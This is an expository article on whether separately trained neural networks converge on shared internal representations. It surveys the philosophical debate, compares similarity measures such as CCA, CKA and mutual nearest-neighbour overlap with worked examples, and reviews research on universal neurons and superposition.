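# Evidence that different neural networks converge on shared representations

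## What neural networks represent, and what it would mean for them to agree

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to do a task such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a sentence. Between its input and its output, it computes long lists of numbers that serve as its internal description of the input. Networks trained separately, on different data and with different designs, often have internal descriptions that resemble one another. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy still debate how far the resemblance goes and what causes it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) gave an especially ambitious answer in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

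### Layers, activity and the ways networks differ

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and adds up the products. In most designs, it then applies a simple function to each sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The results are the activities of the layer's units, or neurons, with one number per unit. For a given input, such as a photograph of a dog, the activities of all the units in a layer form an activity vector. A vector of n numbers defines a point in a space of n dimensions, so a collection of photographs forms a cloud of points in the layer's activity space.

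That vector is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. Huh and colleagues write a representation as a function f: X → ℝⁿ, which assigns a vector of n numbers to every input in a domain X. Different layers give different representations, so any comparison between networks has to state which layers it compares. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes an image classifier in which early layers may detect edges while later layers respond to parts of objects. Landau and Keren also point out that philosophers use the word more strictly, requiring a representation to be about something and to be capable of misrepresenting it.

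Two networks can differ in architecture, training objective, modality, training data and seed. The architecture is the number of layers, their widths and how they connect. The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as the share of photographs that the network labels correctly, or its success at predicting the next word of a text or filling in a hidden patch of an image. The modality is the kind of input, such as images, text or sound, and networks with the same modality can still be trained on different data. The seed sets the random weights a network has before training.

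Changing only the random seed changes the vectors that training produces. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, give the example of running the same algorithm twice on the same data to obtain word vectors. The two runs' vectors for "cat" will point in different directions, though the two full sets of vectors differ only by a simple transformation.

### Why nobody can compare networks unit by unit

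For example, a layer with two units might produce the activity vector (3, 1) for one input and (1, 2) for another. If the next layer has a single unit with weights 2 and 5, that unit computes 2×3 + 5×1 = 11 for the first input and 2×1 + 5×2 = 12 for the second.

Rotating the whole activity space by 90 degrees turns the vector (3, 1) into (−1, 3) and (1, 2) into (−2, 1). If the next layer's weights are rotated in the same way, from (2, 5) to (−5, 2), the unit above still computes 5 + 6 = 11 for the first input and 10 + 2 = 12 for the second. In general, if h is the activity vector, W the next layer's weights and R any rotation, then replacing h by Rh and W by WRᵀ gives WRᵀRh = Wh, because RᵀR is the identity. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, even though the first unit's activity on the first input is 3 in one network and −1 in the other.

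When each unit in a layer applies its own simple function, the original architecture usually cannot produce the rotated activity without an extra linear step. The units can always be reordered, however. Swapping two units along with the weights that lead into and out of them leaves the outputs unchanged, so even in these layers "unit 7" in one network has no reason to correspond to "unit 7" in another. If the layers have different widths, some units have no possible partner. Neuroscientists face an equivalent difficulty when they test a computer model against a brain. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the need to define which units of the model correspond to which channels of the recording, such as single cells.

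A rotation preserves every distance and angle between activity vectors. For example, the points (3, 1) and (1, 2) are √5 apart, and so are their rotated counterparts, (−1, 3) and (−2, 1). For this reason, most methods for scoring agreement start from relations among inputs. In an illustration from the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), two representations that look different appear much more alike after one is rotated by 90 degrees.

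### The quarrel over shared content

Philosophers took up this problem before most engineers did. In the 1980s neural networks, then discussed under the name connectionism, seemed to offer an alternative to the classical theory of the mind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view that the mind resembles a digital computer processing a symbolic language. Paul Churchland became connectionism's best-known philosophical advocate, and *Churchland on Connectionism* (Laakso and Cottrell, 2012) traces that role to a 1986 paper. He held that a network's activity space captures meaning, with similar contents lying close together. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, gave the idea some support. When Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg grouped its internal activity patterns by closeness in 1987, the patterns for hard "c" and "k" were grouped together,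 and at the coarsest level the vowels separated from the consonants.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the view in their book *Holism* (1992). If a concept is a position in a space, then two people share the concept only if they share the space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are the same. Deciding whether one of my dimensions is the same as one of yours requires an account of sameness of meaning, which the theory was supposed to supply. The objection is stronger for neural networks, since two of them can have different numbers of units and differently weighted connections. If Fodor and Lepore are right, the theory gives no sense in which two such networks have the same content, or even similar content.

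In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) accepted that the meaning of an activity pattern depends on its relations to other patterns, but argued that those relations can be compared across networks. Their method gives two networks the same set of inputs, measures the distance between every pair of activity vectors within each network, and correlates the two lists of distances. The correlation stays the same if one network's activity vectors are rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly rescaled, and the networks can have different numbers of units.

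They tried it on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample came as a series of readings of light at different wavelengths. Laakso and Cottrell wrote the samples in four formats, which they likened to the sense organs of different species:

- 12 readings as numbers between 0 and 1;
- the same readings in binary, as 96 zeros and ones;
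- the same readings again, each one spread as a bump across five input units;
- no readings at all, only the sample's serial number as three digits.

For each format they trained five networks that had three hidden units (units in the layer between input and output) and differed in their seeds. From each network they obtained 196,251 distances, one for every pair of the 627 samples.

Correlations between networks with the same input format were all above 0.87. They were all above 0.8 across the three formats that carried the light readings, and somewhat lower between those networks and the ones given serial numbers. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation was 0.934, both for networks given light readings and for those given serial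 numbers. The hidden activity correlated with the readings at only 0.23 on average, so it was not simply a copy of the input.

The result across "species" is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Two of the formats based on readings were almost the same (the distances between their raw inputs correlated at nearly 1), and the binary format correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the serial numbers gave a really different input, and in the second experiment the correlation between serial-number networks and light-reading networks fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely cause, but they did not test this. All the networks also learned the same five labels. To apply the labels correctly, a network has to keep the reds together and apart from the blues, whatever the input format, so some of the agreement probably comes from the labels. The experiment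 does establish that networks with different numbers of units can be compared, and that they can be very similar when they share a task and inputs. Fodor and Lepore had doubted that anyone could show this.

Churchland had called the work "a decisive answer", but Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that it answered a different question. Each dimension of an activity space corresponds to a neuron, and a position along it is how strongly that neuron fires. Each dimension of a semantic space corresponds to a property, such as the width of a nose in a space of faces. Showing that two brains with different numbers of neurons are in similar states does not establish that those states mean similar things, and Churchland had given no argument that they do.

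Suppose, as Fodor and Lepore do, that my only semantic dimensions are hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light, while you have those three plus animacy, on which you place rocks above turtles. Our concepts of a rock match on every dimension we share, but it would be odd to call them similar. This is a good objection to Churchland's proposal to compare spaces by finding the smaller one inside the larger. It is weaker against Laakso and Cottrell's method, which measures distances over all the units, so a difference over animacy would have to affect the distance between rocks and turtles. Fodor and Lepore also had a broader objection that a better similarity score cannot answer. Theories of meaning need sameness, whereas things are always similar in some respect. For example, being comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only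 comatose.

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) defends the relational view for language models, on which a word's meaning lies in its closeness to other words, not in its location in any particular space. Ramidi and Scharp hold the same view of vectors for words, images and sounds. On the other side, Landau and Keren revive a problem of Fodor's. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a network receives a picture of a dog, and sometimes when it receives a picture of a horse in bad light. The problem is to explain why the state represents dogs, with the horse as an error, rather than dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Correlation with the input cannot settle this, and neither can a second network with the same pattern of similarities, since the same question arises about that network. Landau and Keren think the answer has to come from the job a state does inside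 the system, in particular how later parts of the network use it.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

People who say that networks share a representation may mean any of these, in order of ambition:

- Agreement: networks that researchers train separately have similar representations.
- Growth: the similarity increases as networks become larger, more capable or more broadly trained. "Convergence" in the strict sense is this claim.
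- Accuracy: what the networks agree on is true to the world.
- Human match: what they agree on is the set of concepts that people use.

Ramidi and Scharp distinguish the first three claims and add two stronger ones, that accuracy is increasing and that the shared structure captures reality at its most fundamental level. They object that Huh and colleagues defend all five without clearly separating them. Growth and accuracy each presuppose agreement, but neither presupposes the other. Evidence for one claim is therefore not yet evidence for the next, and each needs a different sort of comparison.

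Comparing two networks on the same inputs can show that they agree. Showing that agreement grows requires a series of networks ranked by size or ability, and a score that does not rise with size when agreement stays the same. Laakso and Cottrell's figure of 0.934 among networks with three to ten hidden units is good evidence of agreement, but it is not evidence of growth because they did not report that the larger networks agreed better.

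Accuracy requires a comparison with the world, and two networks can agree perfectly about things that don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp give the example of dragons. A network that learns from English places "dragon" near "serpent" and "monster", and one that learns from Portuguese places the Portuguese word for dragon near the words for the same two things. The networks share this structure, but there are no dragons for it to represent accurately. Making the networks larger would not help, because if both learn from texts that repeat the same mistake, they will agree on it more closely the better they learn.

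Testing whether networks represent things as people do requires comparing them with people. In a study that Ramidi and Scharp describe, Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million judgements, some made by people and the rest by two AI models from 2023, about which object in a group was the odd one out. The judgements covered 1,854 objects. The dimensions that best accounted for the models' choices corresponded closely to those behind the human choices. This is direct evidence of a match for everyday objects, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar cases. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long argued that a network may generalise to new cases differently from a person.

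A representation can also be accurate without matching how people group things. The raw light readings of the colour samples were as accurate as the instrument allowed, but when Laakso and Cottrell grouped the samples by those readings, greens were mixed in with other colours. Human-like colour groups appeared only in the networks' hidden layers, after the networks had learned five colour names that people had chosen.

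## How to tell whether two representations are the same

Researchers need a score to claim that two networks agree, and every score counts some differences between representations and ignores others. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation of distances ignored rotations, for example, because rotating a layer's activity doesn't limit what the next layer can compute from it. Common measures differ in what else they ignore, so the same two networks can look identical on one and quite different on another.

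All the similarity measures start from the same data. The researcher gives both networks the same n inputs, picks a layer in each, and writes the activity vectors as the rows of a matrix, X for network A and Y for network B. Each column holds one unit's activity across all the inputs. The matrices have the same number of rows but can have different numbers of columns. Most measures begin by subtracting each column's mean, so that adding the same vector to every row of a matrix doesn't change the result.

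### Five measures

*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) divides measures into two families. The first fits a map that lines up one network's units with the other's, and the second compares the two networks' tables of similarities among the inputs.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** belongs to the first family. It finds a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the narrower layer has no directions left. This gives correlations ρ₁, …, ρₚ, where p is the width of the narrower layer. The score is their average, or the average of their squares:

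CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²) / p

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares only weighted sums of units, so its result is unaffected by any invertible linear change to a representation. Such changes include rotations, but also stretching one direction a thousandfold while leaving the rest alone.

**Procrustes distance** also fits a map, but only allows rotations and reflections. It turns one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other and measures the gap that remains:

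d² = min ‖Y − XR‖² over all R with RᵀR = I
= ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions). If the layers differ in width, researchers pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. They often scale both matrices to ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1 first, which makes the measure ignore uniform rescaling and puts d² between 0 and 2. Another advantage, listed in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), is that Procrustes distance is a true metric, so if representation A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

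**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)**, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced, correlates two lists of distances, as Laakso and Cottrell did, but often by rank:

RSA = correlation of rank(d_A(i, j)) with rank(d_B(i, j)), over all pairs i < j

With straight-line distances, this version is unaffected by any change that left their correlation the same, and also by any other change that keeps the distances in the same order, such as squaring them.

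**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** became the most popular measure after Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. It builds a similarity matrix for each network, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the activity vectors for inputs i and j, which is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. CKA treats the two matrices as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

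CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Linear CKA gives a score from 0 to 1. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling a representation doesn't change the score, but stretching it more in one direction than another does. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different similarity function, or kernel.

**Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN)**, the main measure that Huh and colleagues used, keeps much less. For each input i, it finds the set N(i) of the k inputs closest to i in each network, and counts how many members the two sets share:

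mKNN = (1 / nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

It ignores any change that leaves these sets alone, however much the distances themselves change.

### Layers with more units than inputs

CCA ignores any invertible linear change to a layer's representation, which the next layer's weights can compensate for just as they can for a rotation. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure this tolerant becomes useless once a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs.

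A measure that ignores every invertible linear change can treat two representations as the same even when they place different inputs close together. Suppose network A represents a dog as (1, 0, 0), a wolf as (1, 0.1, 0) and a car as (0, 0, 1), so the dog is close to the wolf. Network B swaps the vectors for the wolf and the car, so the dog is close to the car. Each network's three vectors are linearly independent, so an invertible matrix can turn A's representation of these inputs exactly into B's.

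The same argument works for n inputs and n or more units, as long as the activity vectors are independent. Any two such representations have a CCA score of 1 with each other, and both get the same score against any third representation. Using more test inputs would help, but some image networks have layers with more units than their training sets have images.

Kornblith and colleagues also objected that CCA gives the same score to networks that match only in directions of large variation as to networks that match only in directions of tiny variation. The directions of large variation largely determine the distances between inputs, and networks that start from different seeds tend to develop similar ones.

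One test of the measures used ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, trained from different seeds. For each layer in one copy, a measure was right if the layer it scored as most similar in another copy was at the same depth. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time. CCA was right 1.4% of the time with averaged correlations and 10.6% with averaged squares. The refinements of CCA that were tested reached at most 15.1%.

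The gap was much smaller for Transformers, the design behind most language models. Their layers all had the same width in this experiment, and every measure did reasonably well, with CCA with squared correlations among the best. So the test is strong evidence against CCA for layers of very unequal or very large width, but weak evidence against it elsewhere. CKA is not entirely free of the width problem either. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated networks get higher CKA scores as they become wider.

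### Five points on a line

The measures can disagree widely even when each network has only one unit. Suppose network A places five inputs at 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, and network B places them at the cubes of those numbers: 0, 1, 27, 216 and 1,000.

In both networks, the first input's nearest neighbour is the second, and every other input's nearest neighbour is the one just before it. The nearest neighbours match for all five inputs, so mKNN with k = 1 is 1.

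Linear CKA starts by subtracting the mean from each list, 4 for A and 248.8 for B. A's values become −4, −3, −1, 2 and 6, and B's become −248.8, −247.8, −221.8, −32.8 and 751.2. With one unit per network, linear CKA is the squared correlation of the two lists. The products of matching values add up to 6,402, and the squares add up to 66 for A and 737,878.8 for B. CKA is therefore 6,402² / (66 × 737,878.8), or about 0.84. It is below 1 mainly because the fifth input is far from all the others in B.

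| Measure | What it ignores | Score on the five points |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (average of squares) | Shifts and every invertible linear change | 0.84 |
| Procrustes, d² after scaling | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling | 0.17 (0 means identical) |
| RSA by rank | The same, and any change that keeps the order of distances | 0.96 |
| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling | 0.84 |
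| mKNN, k = 1 | Any change that keeps each input's nearest neighbour | 1 |

CCA equals CKA here only because each network has a single unit, so there is just one direction to compare. The two usually differ in wider layers.

The perfect mKNN score also depends on the choice of k. In network A, the fourth input's second-nearest neighbour is the fifth input, at a distance of 4. In network B, the fifth input is 784 away from the fourth, while the second input is 215 away, so the networks no longer agree completely when k = 2.

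### From neighbours to distances

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arranged the things that measures compare by how much each one determines. Leaving out some intermediate steps, the order from weakest to strongest is:

1. the set of each input's k nearest neighbours;
2. each input's full ranking of the other inputs by distance;
3. the order of all the distances in the network, whichever inputs they join;
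4. the distances up to uniform rescaling;
5. the distances themselves.

Each level determines the ones before it. For example, ranking all the other inputs by their distance from a given input also identifies its k nearest neighbors. mKNN belongs to the first level and linear CKA to the fourth. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) similarly distinguish ordinal measures, which use only the order of distances, from cardinal ones such as CKA, which use their size.

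Agreement does not carry over in the other direction, and a counterexample for each step needs only a handful of points:

- From neighbours to rankings: the five points above have the same nearest neighbours, but the fourth input ranks the fifth second in A and last in B.
- From rankings to the order of all distances: put four inputs at 0, 1, 10 and 12 in one network and at 0, 2, 10 and 11 in another. Every input ranks the other three in the same way. The closest pair in the first network is the first two inputs, though, and in the second it is the last two.
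- From the order to the distances: put three inputs at 0, 1 and 3 in one network and at 0, 1 and 10 in another. The distances are 1, 2 and 3 in the first and 1, 9 and 10 in the second, in the same order. Linear CKA is about 0.94.
- From rescaled to exact distances: multiply every position by ten. CKA is still 1, but every distance has changed.

The third step can matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues show that stretching distances while keeping their order can bring CKA close to zero if the inputs vary along few directions relative to the number of inputs. Neighbour sets, rankings and rank-based RSA would still match perfectly.

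Shi and colleagues also place minimum spanning trees in this order. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins all the inputs with the least total length. The ranking of all distances together determines the tree, but the separate rankings from each input do not, and the tree does not determine the neighbour sets. Two networks can therefore match on either the tree or the neighbour sets without matching on the other, so neither match is the stronger result.

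The order is guaranteed only for exact agreement, which real networks never reach. Suppose three inputs are at 0, 1 and 2.01 in one network and at 0, 1 and 1.99 in another. CKA is above 0.9999, but the middle input has a different nearest neighbour in each network, so mKNN with k = 1 is only two thirds. A high CKA score therefore doesn't guarantee a high mKNN score, even though CKA compares more.

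Shi and colleagues checked whether stretched distances explain the differences between real networks, using 136 pairs of a vision network and a language model. For each pair, they fitted the language model's squared distances to the vision network's, first with a straight line and then with any increasing curve. In the median pair, the curve accounted for only a further 0.04% of the total discrepancy at middle layers and 0.12% at last layers. For these networks, then, the distinction between the order of distances and their sizes matters mostly in theory. The networks differ in which inputs are closer together, and stretching the scale can't change that.

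### Low CKA between networks that compute the same thing

CKA can be written as a sum over pairs of directions, one from each network, with each pair weighted by the product of the variances along its two directions. Kornblith and colleagues meant this weighting as an advantage over CCA because it keeps low-variance directions from dominating the score, but it also means a few high-variance directions can determine the result.

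*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that CKA can be close to zero for two networks even when the next layer's outputs are identical. Both networks encode the same two independent properties of the input. In one, the first property has M times the weight of the second in the similarity matrix, and in the other the weights are reversed. The next layer's weights compensate for the difference. CKA is then 2M / (M² + 1), which is about 0.20 when M is 10 and 0.02 when M is 100. Networks whose units turn negative sums into zero can be reweighted this way because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the unit's activity but nothing after it. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) discusses this rescaling as one of a family of changes that leave a network's function unchanged.

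Irrelevant activity causes a similar problem. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyzes two representations that are identical except that one also contains strong random noise. With enough units, their CKA is at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of directions the original representation uses and P is the number of inputs. For ten directions and a thousand inputs, this limit is 0.1. The limit is the same whether or not later layers use the noise.

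Changing the activity for a single input can also lower the score. If A's activity for the last input in the five-point example changes from 10 to 100 and its activity for the other inputs stays the same, CKA between the old and new versions is about 0.73. A classifier that picks out the last input by checking whether the activity exceeds 8 would give the same answers for both versions.

These cases are a reason for caution in reading a low CKA score as proof that two networks work differently. Most of them were constructed to make that point, so they are weaker evidence about how often trained networks differ in such ways.

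### Checking the measures against behaviour

High similarity scores can also mislead. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that do not. It first compared CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. PWCCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to the directions that matter more to the representation.

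One study deleted a layer's directions of variation, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, it trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge from what was left whether a film review was positive. With nothing deleted, the last layer's probe was right about 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The study then recorded how much had to be deleted before each measure put the damaged layer further from the original than the same layer in a copy of the network trained from another seed. For CKA, this took 97% of the directions, by which point the probe's accuracy had fallen to 63%. Procrustes distance needed about 85%, with the probe at 70%, and PWCCA about 55%, with the probe at 75%.

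PWCCA did badly on the opposite test because it responded strongly to a difference that hardly mattered. It gave a larger distance between layer 7 of two BERT networks trained from different seeds than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same network, although the seed had little effect on probe accuracy and depth had a large one.

Ding and colleagues then measured, over larger sets of networks, how well each distance tracked differences in behaviour. The figures are rank correlations, so 1 would mean that the networks a measure called most different were always the ones that behaved most differently:

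| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer (BERT) | Probe on film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and directions deleted (BERT) | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed of the final training stage (BERT) | Sentence pairs that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds of both training stages (BERT) | Stress test with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
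| Seeds of both training stages (BERT) | Stress test with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed (image classifiers) | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computable |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent of the three, though its lead over CKA was small on average. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows theoretically that if, after suitable scaling, the Procrustes distance between two representations is small, linear decoders extract similar signals from them on average.

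The last three rows matter more than the ranking. The networks in them differed in how well they handled unusual inputs, and no measure reliably detected those differences from the networks' activity on ordinary inputs. Ding and colleagues suggest that the differences in accuracy may have been too small to detect. In the third row, where accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, all three measures did find a signal. Even so, a high score on familiar inputs is weak evidence that two networks will respond alike to unfamiliar ones.

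A larger comparison, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), found no measure that was generally best. It ran 24 measures through six tests on 14 network designs that process images, text or graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two tests checked whether a measure tracked differences in accuracy and in individual predictions. Three checked whether it could sort networks by how they were trained: on scrambled labels, with a planted clue that gave away the answer, or on altered copies of the inputs. The last checked whether layers further apart within a network scored as less similar.

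Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for vision. It is closely related to mKNN and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs in either set of neighbours. The tests also varied widely in difficulty. With the planted clue, CKA, RSA and Jaccard similarity all sorted one set of image classifiers perfectly, scoring 1.00. For BERT, no measure scored above 0.64, and CKA scored 0.38.

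Small choices in preparing the data could matter as much as the choice of measure. Klabunde and colleagues tested Procrustes distance with and without first scaling each matrix to the same overall size. On the BERT networks with scrambled labels, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled one 0.86. On a graph network, the correlation with differences in predictions was 0.63 for the scaled version and −0.18 for the unscaled one.

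Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the related distance correlation for language models, and Jaccard similarity for vision models. Their advice applies to comparing the last hidden layers of networks that share a design and were trained to classify. None of the six tests in their benchmark compared a vision network with a language model, so the results don't show which measure to trust for that comparison.

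## Whether networks learn the same individual features

CKA and mKNN compare whole layers, and two layers can score highly on both even if no unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have made the more specific claim that separately trained networks often develop the same individual features. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, such as the presence of a curve.

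*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposes that similar features and circuits form across different networks and tasks, a claim it calls universality. It defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activity space, meaning a weighted sum of the layer's neurons, though a single neuron is often enough. A circuit is a connected set of features that carries out a computation.

Their main example is the curve detector. In an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found a family of neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation, and the family covers all orientations. When they rotated an image that strongly activated one neuron, that neuron's activity faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also worked out from the weights how the network detects curves,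 then set new weights by hand to detect them the same way, which largely reproduced the original neurons' behaviour.

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. All four also had neurons that detect a boundary between coarse and fine patterns. A few such features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

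Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal, which is fair. Researchers already agreed that the first layer of an image network learns simple edge-like filters, and curve detectors appear only a few layers later, so they reveal little about whether networks share features such as dog heads. Olah and colleagues also warned that neurons in two networks can be highly correlated without encoding the same property. For example, a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same photographs.

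If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it to interpret each new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to study every important network from scratch.

### Matching neurons between networks

Five years earlier, Li, Yosinski and colleagues had made a more systematic comparison in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four image classifiers with nearly the same design as AlexNet on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. Each network classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the test photographs correctly. For each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activity correlated most strongly with its own.

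In the first layer, the best of these correlations were near 1 and the worst were around 0.3. Some features therefore appeared reliably in separate networks, while others had no clear counterpart. On average, neurons matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. A different measure of how much one neuron's activity reveals about another's gave similar results.

Many matches became much worse when each neuron needed its own partner. Li and colleagues suggested that the networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same job. If one network describes human faces with six neurons and another with five, five pairs can match well, but the sixth neuron ends up with an unrelated partner. They also found that groups of neurons in different networks tended to cover the same subspace (a smaller space within the activity space, such as a plane in three dimensions), even though the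 individual neurons differed.

Those networks shared a design, a task and a training set. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Amil Dravid and colleagues looked for matches among eight image networks that differed in all three. Five analysed images and had learned from labels, captions or the images alone. The other three generated images. The researchers used a generator to produce 1,600 images, gave them to the other networks, and correlated the neurons' activity across all positions and images. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches.

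This typically left about 50 shared concepts, including objects and parts of objects, such as heads, hands and shirts, and visual properties, such as contours and shading. Dravid and colleagues also adjusted a generator's input until its matched neurons behaved like those of another network given a photograph of a dog. The generator, trained only on pictures of cats, produced a cat in the dog's pose. This is better evidence than correlation alone that the matched neurons carry the same information. Still, 50 concepts are a small part of what networks with thousands of neurons encode.

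### Why the best match needs a baseline

Picking the best match from many candidates makes neurons look more alike than they are. Suppose a neuron has nothing in common with any of the 100,000 neurons in another network, and a researcher compares them on 100 unrelated inputs. Most of the correlations will be within about 0.1 of zero, but the largest will be about 0.4 by chance.

Using more inputs removes chance matches, but neurons can also resemble one another for uninteresting reasons. For example, if many neurons in a language model are more active on common words than on rare ones, almost any neuron will have a fairly good match. Researchers also need to know whether single neurons are special, because if a network stored its information in arbitrary mixtures of neurons, some of those mixtures would still resemble a given neuron in another network.

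Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, designed a baseline for this problem. They studied copies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, trained from five different seeds. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one copy, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. They then mixed the neurons of each layer at random, which is roughly a random rotation, and found the highest correlation with any of the mixtures. The difference is the neuron's excess correlation:

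excess(i) = average over the other copies of [best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture]

Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation, meaning its best-match correlation minus a baseline, was above 0.5. They acknowledged that this threshold had no principled basis. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, another language model, and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. The copies of each model shared a design and a training set, so networks that differ in more than their random seed would probably have fewer matches.

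Most of the neurons that passed had a clear meaning. Some were active for one particular word, for the word after a comma, or throughout medical text. For 18 letters of the alphabet, a neuron was most active on the letter itself and then on words beginning with it. In later layers, some neurons raised or lowered the probability of a whole class of next words, such as years between 1700 and 2050.

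*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 networks. They appeared early, and over 80% of them remained universal at later stages. Switching them off made the networks' predictions significantly worse.

Gurnee and colleagues suspected that larger networks might have fewer universal neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested networks with between 80 million and 30 billion parameters (mostly weights). They paired two neurons if each was the other's single best match. The number of pairs R grew with the number of neurons N according to

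R = cN^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

If α is 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched neurons, so the matched share falls to about 40% of what it was. In both language models and image networks, the number of matched neurons rose with size while their share fell. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with size, so the matching procedure alone cannot explain the growth in trained networks.

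These counts cannot be compared directly with Gurnee and colleagues' 1.3%, because two neurons can be each other's best match without being highly correlated. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the share falls because a network gives its most important features their own neurons, which then recur in other networks. They propose that less important features have to share neurons, in combinations that differ between networks.

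### Neurons with several meanings

Olah and colleagues found neurons that seemed to be shared by several features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers checked whether these had a visual property in common and concluded that they did not. Neurons like this are called polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Olah and colleagues traced one case in InceptionV1, where a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still separate the two as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

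Suppose a layer with two neurons encodes cats as (1, 0), dogs as (0, 1) and cars as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is active for cats and cars, and the second for dogs and cars, so neither neuron has a single meaning, though each of the three directions does. The activity (0.7, 0.7) could also come from a faint cat and a faint dog, but a car is more likely if most pictures contain only one of the three things. Another network could encode the same three things along different directions, so the two networks' features could match well even if their neurons match poorly.

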